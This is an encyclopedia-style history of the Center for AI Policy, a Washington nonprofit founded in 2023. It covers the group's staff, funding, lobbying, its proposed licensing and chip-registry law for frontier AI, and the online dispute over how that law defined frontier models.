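# The Center for AI Policy: its founding in 2023 and its early strategy in Washington

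## How the Center for AI Policy was set up in 2023

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Thomas Larsen, a technical AI safety researcher, founded it in mid-2023. It never employed more than ten people full time, and it lost its funding in 2025.

Larsen and his colleagues wanted Congress to act before AI systems became able to cause a catastrophe. In an October 2023 letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the White House, Larsen (2023) wrote of "a significant chance" that AI systems would pose serious threats to national security within three to ten years. People might use them to develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or the systems might pursue goals their designers never intended, a problem researchers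 call misalignment. In CAIP's first public announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) argued that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, they would need to control computing resources, understand the risks and be ready to shut projects down. Larsen called this capacity a "stop button for AI", and CAIP's proposed law would have created a federal authority with such powers.

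The name invites confusion with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a separate group that began lobbying in Washington at about the same time.

Most of the record of CAIP's first year comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is by Jason Green-Lowe, its second executive director, who wrote it in 2025 as a public appeal for donations when the organisation was about a month from closing. He therefore had an incentive to stress how much a small and inexperienced team had done. The outside documents that exist mostly confirm his dates.

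### Washington in the spring of 2023

CAIP's founders were responding to several recent events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and suggested that Congress create an agency to license the most capable models. Company heads rarely ask for licensing in their own industry, and the hearing made the idea respectable in Washington before CAIP existed.

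Two weeks later, on 30 May, CAIS published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among the witnesses at a Senate hearing on 25 July, where Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made opening statements (U.S. Senate, 2023).

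Green-Lowe later described that spring as a lost opportunity. Congress "panicked" over the warnings, he wrote, but people worried about AI safety had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates to promote one. This account supported his argument for more spending on advocacy, but it also fits what CAIP's founders believed at the time. In his August 2023 announcement, Larsen wrote of harnessing "the current energy" to pass a law during "this policy window". He thought the window was open then, whereas Green-Lowe, looking back, placed it in the spring, which would mean that CAIP opened just as the best moment was passing.

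### What a 501(c)(4) may do

CAIP's founders set it up as a 501(c)(4) organisation, a legal form that suited lobbying. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(4) may spend all its effort on lobbying for its cause, and it may back candidates for office as long as electoral work is not its main activity. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income. Donors to ordinary charities, or 501(c)(3) organisations, can deduct their gifts, but these charities may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates.

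This meant that CAIP's staff could ask congressional offices for a particular bill as often as they liked. They could also take sides in elections, and in 2024 they endorsed two congressional candidates. The drawback for fundraising was that donors could not deduct gifts to CAIP, whereas a gift to a charity could lower their tax bill. The Center for AI Policy's *2024 Democratic National Convention* page described this tradeoff to prospective donors as more influence on policy but no charitable deduction.

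### The launch and the first announcement

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four people. Green-Lowe, who does not name them, says all were volunteers and none had any political experience. The first public announcement came on 28 August, when Larsen posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Larsen listed three people, including himself as chief executive, and added that CAIP had advisers at other organisations and many volunteers.

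Larsen came from technical research. He had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first to study how to keep very capable AI under human control. The Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* page adds that he had done contract work for OpenAI. CAIP later said he moved into politics because he had noticed that very few safety researchers were passing on what they knew to policymakers.

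Green-Lowe, the legislative director, was a lawyer whose earlier work had been outside Congress. After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, he worked for small firms that represented plaintiffs, including tenants facing eviction and workers who had lost their jobs. He also litigated product safety cases and, as a compliance counselor, helped homeless shelters deal with the federal rules attached to their funding. He said that litigation taught him how many loopholes lie between a law and its enforcement, and that compliance work made him dislike red tape. Both lessons were relevant to what would be his main task, drafting a regulatory bill. He had also built some statistical models and had considered himself an effective altruist for well over a decade.

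Jakub Kraus was chief operating officer. He had studied data science and mathematics at the University of Michigan, where he led a campus AI safety group. He had also been a research assistant at CAIS, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jakub Kraus* page.

The announcement was mainly a recruitment notice. Larsen wanted to hire an AI policy analyst and a communications director, but warned that he did not know how many people CAIP could afford. He did not say where the jobs were, and the only reader who commented asked about their location.

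### The first money

In August, Larsen named two sources of initial funding: Lightspeed Grants and private donors, whom he did not identify. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, the month CAIP launched. In the announcement, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone complained that existing funders took months to answer and left new projects in limbo. He offered grants of between $5,000 and $5 million from a starting budget of $5 million. The application form was supposed to take an hour or two, the deadline was 6 July, and applicants could expect an answer within 60 days, or 14 if they asked for the fast track. This timing suited CAIP, a volunteer group with a political deadline in mind.

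Lightspeed's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and for many years one of the largest donors to AI risk work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which also distributes Tallinn's money, later reported that Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice the original budget. Its published list covers most of the grants in that round but does not name CAIP, so it is unclear how much CAIP received.

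Larsen already knew this circle of donors. He and Habryka, with four others, wrote *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on about $12 million that the Long-Term Future Fund, another backer of AI safety projects, had paid out since January 2022. This suggests that Larsen founded CAIP with contacts among AI safety donors of a kind he lacked in Congress. Their co-authorship isn't evidence about how Lightspeed reached its decision, since about five evaluators assessed the applications in consultation with the funders.

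The source of the money soon became a political issue. Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, a Politico article from early 2024, that CAIP and CAIS drew on organisations with close ties to the AI industry, such as Lightspeed and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. The article does not separate the two groups' funders, and Larsen's announcement mentioned only Lightspeed. CAIP said that it took no industry funding. Both statements can be true, because the grant came from Tallinn's own fortune and not from an AI company. Tallinn still had a stake in the industry, since he had invested early in DeepMind and had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

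### The revised announcement of autumn 2023

That autumn the Center for AI Policy published a second version of its announcement, with a 30 October deadline for job applications. The organisation now described itself as based in Washington and gave its tax status as 501(c)(4). Larsen had become executive director and Kraus operations director. The new version no longer included the terms "stop button" and "extinction", and referred to catastrophic risk throughout.

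A fourth member, Olivia Jimenez, was chief of staff. She had organised programmes to build up AI safety research at universities in the United States and India, and the Center for AI Policy's *Olivia Jimenez* page also lists policy work in industry and government. Green-Lowe's remark about a team with no political experience described the group in June and was a little out of date by October.

A few months after its founding, CAIP was still looking for a communications director, but it had replaced the opening for a policy analyst with one for a government affairs director, who would plan and carry out the campaign to get a bill passed. The team thought it was good at designing policy but said it needed "more advocacy, policy, and DC experience".

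Funding limited how fast CAIP could grow. It called itself "funding constrained" in both announcements, and in the second it told donors that around $150,000 would pay for one more full-time staff member. Smaller gifts would go towards events for policymakers and fees for lawyers and researchers to improve the bill's text. The staffing estimate is plausible for an experienced professional in Washington once payroll taxes and benefits are added to salary, though it came from a group asking for money. At that cost, even a grant of several hundred thousand dollars would have paid for only a handful of staff for a year.

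### New staff, and a new director

The first professional hires arrived in winter 2023, according to Green-Lowe. Outside reporting supports this date. Borderlon found that CAIP registered its first lobbyists late that year and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying between October and December. When Green-Lowe himself was hired is less clear. He wrote that CAIP "originally hired" him as legislative director, but he already held that title in August, months before the hires he called the first. He may have started as one of the volunteers and joined the payroll later.

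Shortly after the new staff joined, much of the original team left for other projects. Green-Lowe gives no reasons. The departures offset much of the hiring, and CAIP had to raise more money before it could recruit again. For most of its first year, it had five or fewer full-time employees.

Larsen was among those who left. CAIP's own documents suggest that the executive director changed slightly earlier than spring 2024, the date given in secondary accounts. Larsen signed his letter to the National AI Advisory Committee as executive director on 18 October 2023. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the 2024 State of the Union* (2024), a press release of 7 March, quotes Green-Lowe as executive director. The handover therefore took place in the twenty weeks between, probably towards the end if the departures followed the winter hires, as Green-Lowe says.

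Larsen moved on to the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, where he wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. He then became lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit presents as its recommendation to US policymakers. Jimenez later worked for the British government's AI Security Institute. Kraus stayed and started CAIP's weekly newsletter and podcast.

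Green-Lowe had never formally led an organisation before. He kept his old job of writing and editing CAIP's model bill while also hiring and managing a new team. CAIP had no fundraiser on staff until October 2024, so he also wrote all the grant applications.

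## The first proposals and the dispute over which models they covered

In the summer of 2023, CAIP's proposed Responsible AI Act was a short summary on its website. It had five main parts: a federal authority for advanced AI, a registry of the chips used to train it, licences for frontier models, strict liability for severe harms, and emergency powers to stop dangerous projects. Most of the argument that followed was about the summary's definition of frontier AI, because it determined who would need a licence.

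### How the parts fitted together

The authority was central because its officials would issue the licences. In his letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, the most formal statement of CAIP's position from that year, Larsen proposed that companies apply for a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model. Officials would grant one if the company's safety and security measures were adequate for the risks of misuse and misalignment. He thought voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were not enough because some companies would never adopt them and all had a financial reason to keep building larger models.

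Licensing only works if officials can find developers who don't apply. CAIP therefore wanted a registry showing each advanced chip's location, owner and use, and the size of the cluster it belonged to. Chips were the obvious thing to track because nobody could train a powerful model without a great many of them. The emergency powers also depended on the registry, because the government can't stop a training run it doesn't know about. The registry would have been better at showing who could train a large model than who was doing so, because officials would have relied largely on owners to report how their chips were used.

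Strict liability was for harms that licensing failed to prevent. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a commentary of 24 October, set the threshold at $100 million in tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries or destroyed property. Above that, a developer would be liable whether or not it had been careless. In most civil lawsuits, the court asks whether the defendant followed accepted good practice, but CAIP's staff argued that AI changes so quickly that any specific standard could be out of date within a few years. They also thought it fair to assume that a developer whose system did so much damage had been careless. This second argument is weaker, since a careful developer might also be liable if a determined criminal misused its model. Liability could not replace licensing, because no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe CAIP was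 most worried about.

Larsen described the emergency powers differently to different audiences. In the August announcement, he wrote of shutting down frontier AI development in a clear emergency. In the letter, he asked for the narrower power of a regulator to pause dangerous projects until their developers put safeguards in place.

The letter also covered foreign policy, which the announcement had left out. Larsen wanted countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until they had adequate safety techniques. The United States would use export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that refused, and would give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces those controls. The committee was a natural audience because, as the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out, Congress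 had asked it to advise on progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks.

### The case for "visibility" and "brakes"

Larsen gave his reasons at greater length in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023), a personal essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 September. He began by claiming that misalignment might be very hard to prevent, citing a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. He took it to mean there was about a 40% chance that making AI safe would be harder than the Apollo programme, which took around a million person-years of work. Fewer than a thousand people were then working on AI safety. Olah had described the chart as a simplified picture, so it is better evidence that informed people were worried than of how hard the problem is.

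Larsen next claimed that, without powerful AI they could trust, governments had to prevent anyone from building systems capable of catastrophe. Some people in the field preferred to build defensive AI that would find and stop rogue systems, but Larsen objected that this plan assumed the defensive systems could be aligned. He also put the chance of catastrophe-capable AI by 2030 at more than 20%, based on recent progress, forecasts by researchers and company heads, and his view that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could be enough.

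If all this was right, the government needed to be able to see danger coming and stop it. For "visibility", Larsen suggested a body to track and forecast AI progress, watermarks linking AI output to the model that produced it, and protection for whistleblowers. His "brakes" were licensing, hardware tracking, emergency powers and stricter export controls. The export controls would cover the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the existing limits. The Commerce Department extended its rules to those chips a month later.

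Under the essay's proposal, the regulator could first use its emergency powers to order a single developer to stop. If the risk was great enough, it could halt dangerous development across the country, and the President and eventually Congress would then have to confirm the decision.

### Why Larsen did not want a short pause

Larsen wrote the essay for a week of debate about pausing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Larsen thought a pause that short would achieve little, and two illustrative growth rates in the essay help explain why.

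He assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed to build a dangerous system by a factor of about 2.5 every year. The computation available to AI laboratories grows about fourfold each year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of about ten (2.5 × 4). If a dangerous system needs a million times more computation than any laboratory has now, laboratories would have enough in six years.

A ban on large training runs does not stop most of this progress. Larsen expected companies to spend a six-month pause buying chips and improving their algorithms, then start much larger runs as soon as it ended. A one-year pause might slow progress a little, but he expected a sudden jump afterward. He conceded that the companies might never fully catch up with where they would have been without a pause, because each successful model helps them raise money for the next. He wanted the capacity for a long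 pause, lasting until developers could show that their systems were safe.

Readers disputed the jump. Greg Colbourn suggested that regulators could raise the limit on computation gradually after a pause and test models at each step. Another commenter thought the size of the jump depended on chipmakers. If they cancelled factories in response to a pause, fewer chips would be available when it ended, but the commenter did not know how far they would cut back.

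Larsen's idea for an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on the same rates. The new body would limit how much computing power anyone could hold without monitoring, keeping that limit below what a dangerous system required. If the requirement fell as fast as he assumed, the limit would have to fall by 60% a year. Monitoring would therefore reach smaller and smaller users, a difficulty CAIP already faced in the United States.

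### The original test for frontier AI

The LessWrong version of the Center for AI Policy announcement drew far more comment than the one on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers went to the summary of the law and compared its definition of frontier AI with models they knew. Larsen edited the text during the argument, so the original test has to be pieced together from what he and his critics wrote. Any one of several criteria was enough to make a model frontier AI:

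- a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge;
- training on one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- a size of 70 or 80 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- a training cost of perhaps $10 million.

The figures for MMLU and tokens are clear from the thread, but those for size and cost are less certain. Larsen referred to a "70B threshold" for size, while a critic wrote of models above 80 billion parameters. The same critic called $10 million a reasonable cost limit, which may have been CAIP's figure or the critic's own suggestion.

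Llama 2, which Meta had released in July for anyone to download, showed that the criteria conflicted. Larsen said that it was the best open model, with a score of 68.9% on MMLU, and that he had deliberately set the threshold just above that. He saw little point in regulating weaker models, because people could use Llama 2 instead, but he thought a stronger model might plausibly be developed into something dangerous.

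However, Meta had trained Llama 2 on more than a trillion tokens. Because meeting one criterion was enough, every version of Llama 2 fell under the definition, including the smallest, with 7 billion parameters. When a commenter pointed this out, Larsen replied that his reasoning had applied only to test scores. He expected developers to get more out of the same amount of data as algorithms improved, so he had chosen a stricter limit for tokens. His reply explained the low limit, but not why the law should cover a model he saw little point in regulating.

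The MMLU criterion was also a problem because GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 70%, and no one in the thread argued that it could cause a catastrophe. One reader said that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 had already passed 70%, and thought that open models might reach 80% within six months. Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government to have the power to refuse a model well before one could.

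### The critics' case and Larsen's concessions

CAIP had said its proposals would "not impede the vast majority of AI developers". One critic responded by listing recent language models trained on at least a trillion tokens: Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. Another searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,276 results. Many of these models are lightly modified copies of the same few originals, and CAIP's summary did not make clear whether each would need its own licence. Even so, the critics were right that the definition covered most of the open language models then in use.

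The criticism was less convincing for image generators. The critic who had searched Hugging Face thought that Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, was within a factor of ten of the token limit. But the critic's own figures, two billion captioned images with slightly under 20 tokens per caption, give about 40 billion tokens. That is one twenty-fifth of the limit, unless the law counted each repeated pass through the data.

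Larsen changed the disputed sentence to say that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated at present. He defended the general point by noting that most AI development involved small systems, such as image classifiers and weather models. A critic replied that people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 files more than 500,000 times, and that about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year concerned language models. By that count, most AI research did not concern language models, so CAIP's original claim could have been literally true. It was still misleading, because the developers most likely to look for reassurance were those building on open language models.

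One commenter called the claim a lie. Another thought that CAIP had made an honest mistake and would correct it. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, replied that an honest mistake would still be damning, because a policy organisation's job is to study its proposals before making them.

Critics also asked what the regulator would do with so many applications. One argued that if officials closely examined thousands of harmless models, everyone would hate the agency and Congress would soon abolish it, but if they approved nearly everything unread, the licence would be worthless. The critic thought an agency could make both mistakes, as the Food and Drug Administration had by approving useless products while blocking good ones. Another participant feared that large companies would treat fines as a business cost while independent developers stopped work and waited for permission.

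Larsen labelled his replies as personal opinions, but as head of the Center for AI Policy he could act on the criticism. He removed the token criterion and promised to exempt open models that were already available, because they could not be recalled by law. Clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption. He also planned to divide the covered models into tiers. Developers in the lower tiers would report to the government but would not need a licence.

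He did not change his position on future open models. He argued that if governments ever halted AI development worldwide, people could continue it using the best open model available, so the government needed the power to stop open models from getting better. Developers who saw open release as a public good could not accept this, regardless of the numbers in the definition.

His main defence was that the definition limited the regulator's authority but did not determine which models it would restrict. In the comments on Larsen's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a wide definition does little harm if officials approve safe models quickly, and suggested that disagreements about scope were really about how good the regulator would be. Tom McGrath, who opposed the plan, agreed with that description of the dispute. He expected a regulator to give too much weight to effective altruists, large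 technology companies, or both.

The essay included safeguards against industry influence. The head of the agency would have to publish any disagreements with its independent licensing judges, and a special section would watch for dangers that officials had ignored. These measures mainly guarded against a regulator that was too lenient, whereas most of the critics feared one that was too strict. The fast track was more relevant to their concern, but Larsen's examples of models that would qualify were recommendation systems, self-driving software, weather prediction and image recognition, while his critics had mainly been defending open language models.

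### Why a fixed limit would not last

The amount of computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, so better thresholds would not have ended the dispute. One commenter on LessWrong supposed that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous at the efficiency of GPT-4's training. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, they would be about a thousand times as efficient after ten years (2^10 = 1,024), and a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP would be just as dangerous.

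The problem is worse at Larsen's own rate of efficiency improvement, a factor of 2.5 a year. The thousandfold gain then takes about seven and a half years, and after ten years the dangerous amount is close to 10^23 FLOP. Meta used more than that to train the largest Llama 2 model in 2023. That model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP using the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token.

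A fixed limit low enough to catch dangerous models ten years later would therefore cover many harmless ones now, while one high enough to spare ordinary developers now would eventually miss dangerous models. The commenter recommended a limit that falls on a schedule, perhaps by half each year, and urged CAIP to admit that its plan would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

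Other readers wanted rules that would keep the number of regulated developers small. One suggested covering only organisations that spent more than $100 million on computation for AI research, which would include all the big laboratories. Another proposed setting the threshold at a percentage of the best current model's performance. Both rules would protect small developers, but neither deals with the commenter's example. Once the leading models are dangerous, those a few years behind will become dangerous too, and by then more people will be able to build them.

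CAIP's answer was to let the regulator change the criteria. In its October commentary, CAIP said the thresholds must account for more efficient algorithms, and mentioned "effective compute", a measure that adjusts the amount of computation for such gains. Adjustable criteria are a reasonable response to these gains, but they give even more discretion to the officials the critics did not trust.

Policy groups still disagree in 2026 about which models to cover. Third Way, a Washington think tank, finds that laws on frontier models most often define them by training computation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would cover only developers that pass both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in annual spending. This test is much narrower than CAIP's, which required a model to meet only one criterion. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wants federal experts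 to maintain and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

### Two other proposals from the same months

CAIP's definition was unusually broad even among people who supported regulation. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues used "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI Regulation* to mean highly capable general models that could threaten public safety. The paper had 24 authors, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They suggested that regulators might begin with models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had used by then. The largest Llama 2 model was trained with less than a hundredth of that.

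Both groups thought a law should cover more than the models already known to be dangerous, because nobody could reliably predict what a model would be able to do before training it. Anderljung and colleagues focused on the next generation of the most advanced models. Larsen also wanted to stop open models from improving on Llama 2, so he needed a much lower threshold for which models the law covered.

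The paper was also more cautious about licensing. It recommended safety standards, ways for regulators to learn what developers were doing, and enforcement, with licensing as one option. It said its definition was too imprecise for a law and left the details to others. CAIP wanted a bill that Congress could pass that session, so it had to choose specific numbers, which critics could then attack.

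Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, avoided the problem by leaving numbers out of their September framework, a brief statement of principles reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Companies could be sued for harms their systems caused, and export controls would limit transfers of advanced models and chips to countries such as China and Russia.

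The overlap between these ideas and CAIP's is not evidence that CAIP influenced them. Altman had suggested licensing to the two senators' subcommittee in May, before CAIP existed. The senators also had wider concerns, extending their licensing rule to high-risk uses such as facial recognition and seeking protections for children and action against deepfakes. They did not propose a chip registry or a power to halt AI development in an emergency. The "safety brakes" in their framework were rights for people affected by AI decisions, including notice and human review.

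The Center for AI Policy welcomed the framework and urged Congress to pass it with several additions. It wanted sellers and buyers of powerful AI chips to report transfers so that the government could keep a registry. It also recommended strict liability, a fast track for harmless models and specific thresholds for licensing. Two months after the argument on LessWrong, it still proposed that passing any one of those thresholds would bring a model under the law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also praised the framework. Because the senators had not said exactly which models would need a licence, both a leading AI company and a group that wanted the power to shut down such companies' projects could support it.

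## Lobbying Congress openly, and CAIP's place among Washington groups

CAIP put specific numbers in its proposal because it wanted Congress to pass a bill soon. In its autumn 2023 announcement, it said that many AI governance organisations were doing research or building credibility to use later. CAIP planned to promote "significant, shippable policy now", while lawmakers were interested, and to build a coalition for the future as it went. Its staff would discuss many kinds of AI risk with policymakers but be open about their focus on catastrophes.

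Lobbying Congress this early was a gamble. A group that spends its first years on research has a better reputation when it asks for something, but by then Congress may have moved on to other issues. CAIP's founders asked before doing that research, when they had few contacts in Washington and critics had already found mistakes in their outline.

### The case for Congress

In 2025, Green-Lowe made the fullest argument for lobbying Congress rather than the White House, the states or the companies. He was asking for donations and already knew how some of the alternatives had turned out. He argued that only Congress can both overrule companies worth billions of dollars and make decisions that last. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. A new president cannot cancel a state law or a court ruling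 in the same way, but Congress can override either, and it very rarely repeals its own laws.

Durability mattered to CAIP because Larsen expected serious threats within three to ten years, and the next presidential election was only about a year away. But the obstacles that make a federal law hard to repeal also make it hard to pass, and Green-Lowe himself called the Congress of 2023 and 2024 historically unproductive. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but it did take effect. The argument for working through Congress therefore depends on both how likely a strong bill was to pass and how long it would have lasted.

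Larsen had earlier objected to voluntary standards, and Green-Lowe added that companies kept control of the process even when they hired outside evaluators. Since no law required an evaluation, the evaluators had little bargaining power, and companies often gave them an unfinished model and too little time. He thought evaluators would be able to speak more freely if the government could block a release after an inadequate audit.

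He also had a practical reason for asking openly for a particular law. Congressional offices may not work out what a group wants unless its lobbyists spell it out. They also want to know whom the group represents, because members look for laws that are popular as well as sound. As far as Green-Lowe knew, CAIP was the only organisation that combined a tax status that allowed it to support bills and candidates, a focus on Congress, a public campaign for mandatory rules on all American developers, and a grassroots network. But CAIP did not hold its first in-person grassroots event until February 2025, so for most of its existence it could not claim to speak for many voters.

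### Doubts among people worried about AI

Some readers of CAIP's announcement on LessWrong thought the organisation could damage the community it came from. One commenter described the site's readers as a "big tent" of people who expected a catastrophe soon, people who thought it unlikely but worth working on, and people mainly interested in rationality. The commenter said the most worried members were using organisations funded by effective altruists to push for laws that would harm things the others cared about, and were mentioning the costs only to play them down. The commenter expected people who disagreed to leave for places they found more honest.

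Another commenter, who did think a catastrophe was likely, felt no duty to protect the coalition. This commenter thought people should say what they believed and speak for themselves more often than for "the AI safety community". The commenter also thought most of the community's policy work so far had been harmful, partly because it had given AI companies power and legitimacy. That record could count for or against a new group, but CAIP was at least asking for powers that the companies would have reason to fear.

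A reader asked Larsen who CAIP's expert advisers were, and whether the developers it hoped to leave alone had checked its claims. He replied that he had not yet asked the advisers if he could name them. CAIP was talking to academics, AI ethics researchers, developers at small companies and other civil society groups. If their feedback showed that the proposals would impede most developers, CAIP would rethink the proposals or stop claiming otherwise. A critic answered that commenters in the thread had already given this feedback, and that dropping the claim would not help the developers. The criticism was fair, since Larsen had published the outline before finishing the conversations that might have exposed its problems.

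One participant suspected that the argument was really about whether an AI catastrophe was a serious danger. Most of the critics did not think it was, so they had a reason to mention only the drawbacks of regulation, while Larsen and his supporters had a reason to play them down. The participant still thought the objections were correct and worth raising.

### Registrations and spending

US law requires lobbyists to register and to report their work every quarter. Green-Lowe and Kraus each registered as an individual with CAIP as the client. Their registrations took effect on 14 July and 1 August 2023, and CAIP's took effect on 20 November. The registration numbers are in a different order, which suggests that the two men filed after CAIP did and gave the dates when they had started lobbying. That would fit the date Politico gave for CAIP's first registrations.

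CAIP was also open about its motives in its legal filings. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* records that Kraus registered to support legislation that "mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". He lobbied the House, and the only bill on his record is the AI Labeling Act of 2023, introduced in the Senate by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. A similar ProPublica record, probably Green-Lowe's, also lists the Blumenthal and Hawley framework.

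The labelling bill would have made companies disclose when content came from AI, but it could not have stopped anyone from building a dangerous model. The senators had not turned their framework into a bill, so CAIP lobbied on existing bills while it drafted its own.

CAIP spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in late 2023 and somewhat less per quarter, on average, after that. Legis1, which summarises lobbying records, puts the total through March 2025 at $483,720, or about $80,000 a quarter. By then CAIP's lobbyists included Brian Waldrip, who had more than sixteen years' experience in the House, and Katherine Forscey, a specialist in technology policy. Legis1 lists $531,720 in filings for Forscey, more than CAIP's total, perhaps because she also lobbied for someone else.

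Legis1 describes CAIP as using only in-house lobbyists, but this may not have been true in 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* covers a client with almost the same name, though it is uncertain whether that client was CAIP. The client employed Cristina Antelo, whom Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* identifies as the head of Ferox Strategies. Her colleagues on the account included a former chief of staff to two members of the House. CAIP needed this kind of experience, but the stated subject of the lobbying was only "artificial intelligence and technology", with no mention of catastrophic risk. If the client was CAIP, it hired experienced outsiders before it had built its own team.

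### Meetings, panels and endorsements

Green-Lowe's account of CAIP's methods describes the organisation in 2025, when it had up to ten employees, so the founding team probably did much less. Most of the work was with congressional staffers, the aides who brief members and help to write bills. About once a quarter, CAIP met for half an hour with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy. Its lobbyists explained the risks and offered to introduce staffers to technical experts, companies that favoured safety rules, and the member's worried constituents. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe.

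CAIP held panels and happy hours to meet staffers who would not otherwise have known about it. The panels covered subjects staffers already followed, such as AI and music, education or national security, and included speakers who disagreed with one another. The happy hours brought staffers together with researchers. Catastrophic risk was not always the advertised subject, but Green-Lowe found that discussing any use of AI closely usually brought up the more threatening risks. CAIP's staff also wrote opinion articles and policy papers, partly because staffers who had seen CAIP in the news were more likely to agree to a meeting.

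Congressional offices often asked CAIP's lobbyists what another group thought of CAIP's policy, because few offices want to sponsor a bill that cannot pass, and a bill's chances depend on who will oppose it. CAIP therefore kept in touch with AI companies, open-source developers, AI ethics advocates and the Recording Industry Association of America, including groups that opposed its proposals. CAIP and these groups sometimes signed each other's open letters or spoke at each other's events. More often, the contact helped CAIP describe another group's position accurately, or change its own proposal when someone pointed out a way to reduce the cost without losing safety.

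CAIP also endorsed bills written by others. One was the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The bill addressed the fear that a terrorist could use AI to design a biological weapon and then order the material by post. CAIP was the only organisation listed as an endorser. Green-Lowe thought that when no outside group supports such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts do not consider the danger important and work on something else. An endorsement takes little effort and earns some goodwill from the sponsor, but this bill was far smaller than anything CAIP had proposed and placed no duties on AI developers.

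### Fellows, researchers and other lobbyists

Most of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk in Washington went into research and staffing. On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* by Brendan Bordelon, who wrote about CAIP's lobbying a few months later. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

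The fellows were close to the people writing AI policy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

Open Philanthropy also supported the think tanks that Congress turned to for advice. According to Bordelon, it gave the RAND Corporation two grants totaling more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. It had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019. CAIP had far less money. The two RAND grants would have paid for about a hundred people for a year, at CAIP's estimate of $150,000 for each extra employee.

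Some of this network was already promoting licensing before CAIP existed. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the plan was not final. CAIP's outline was not final either, but CAIP had published it online.

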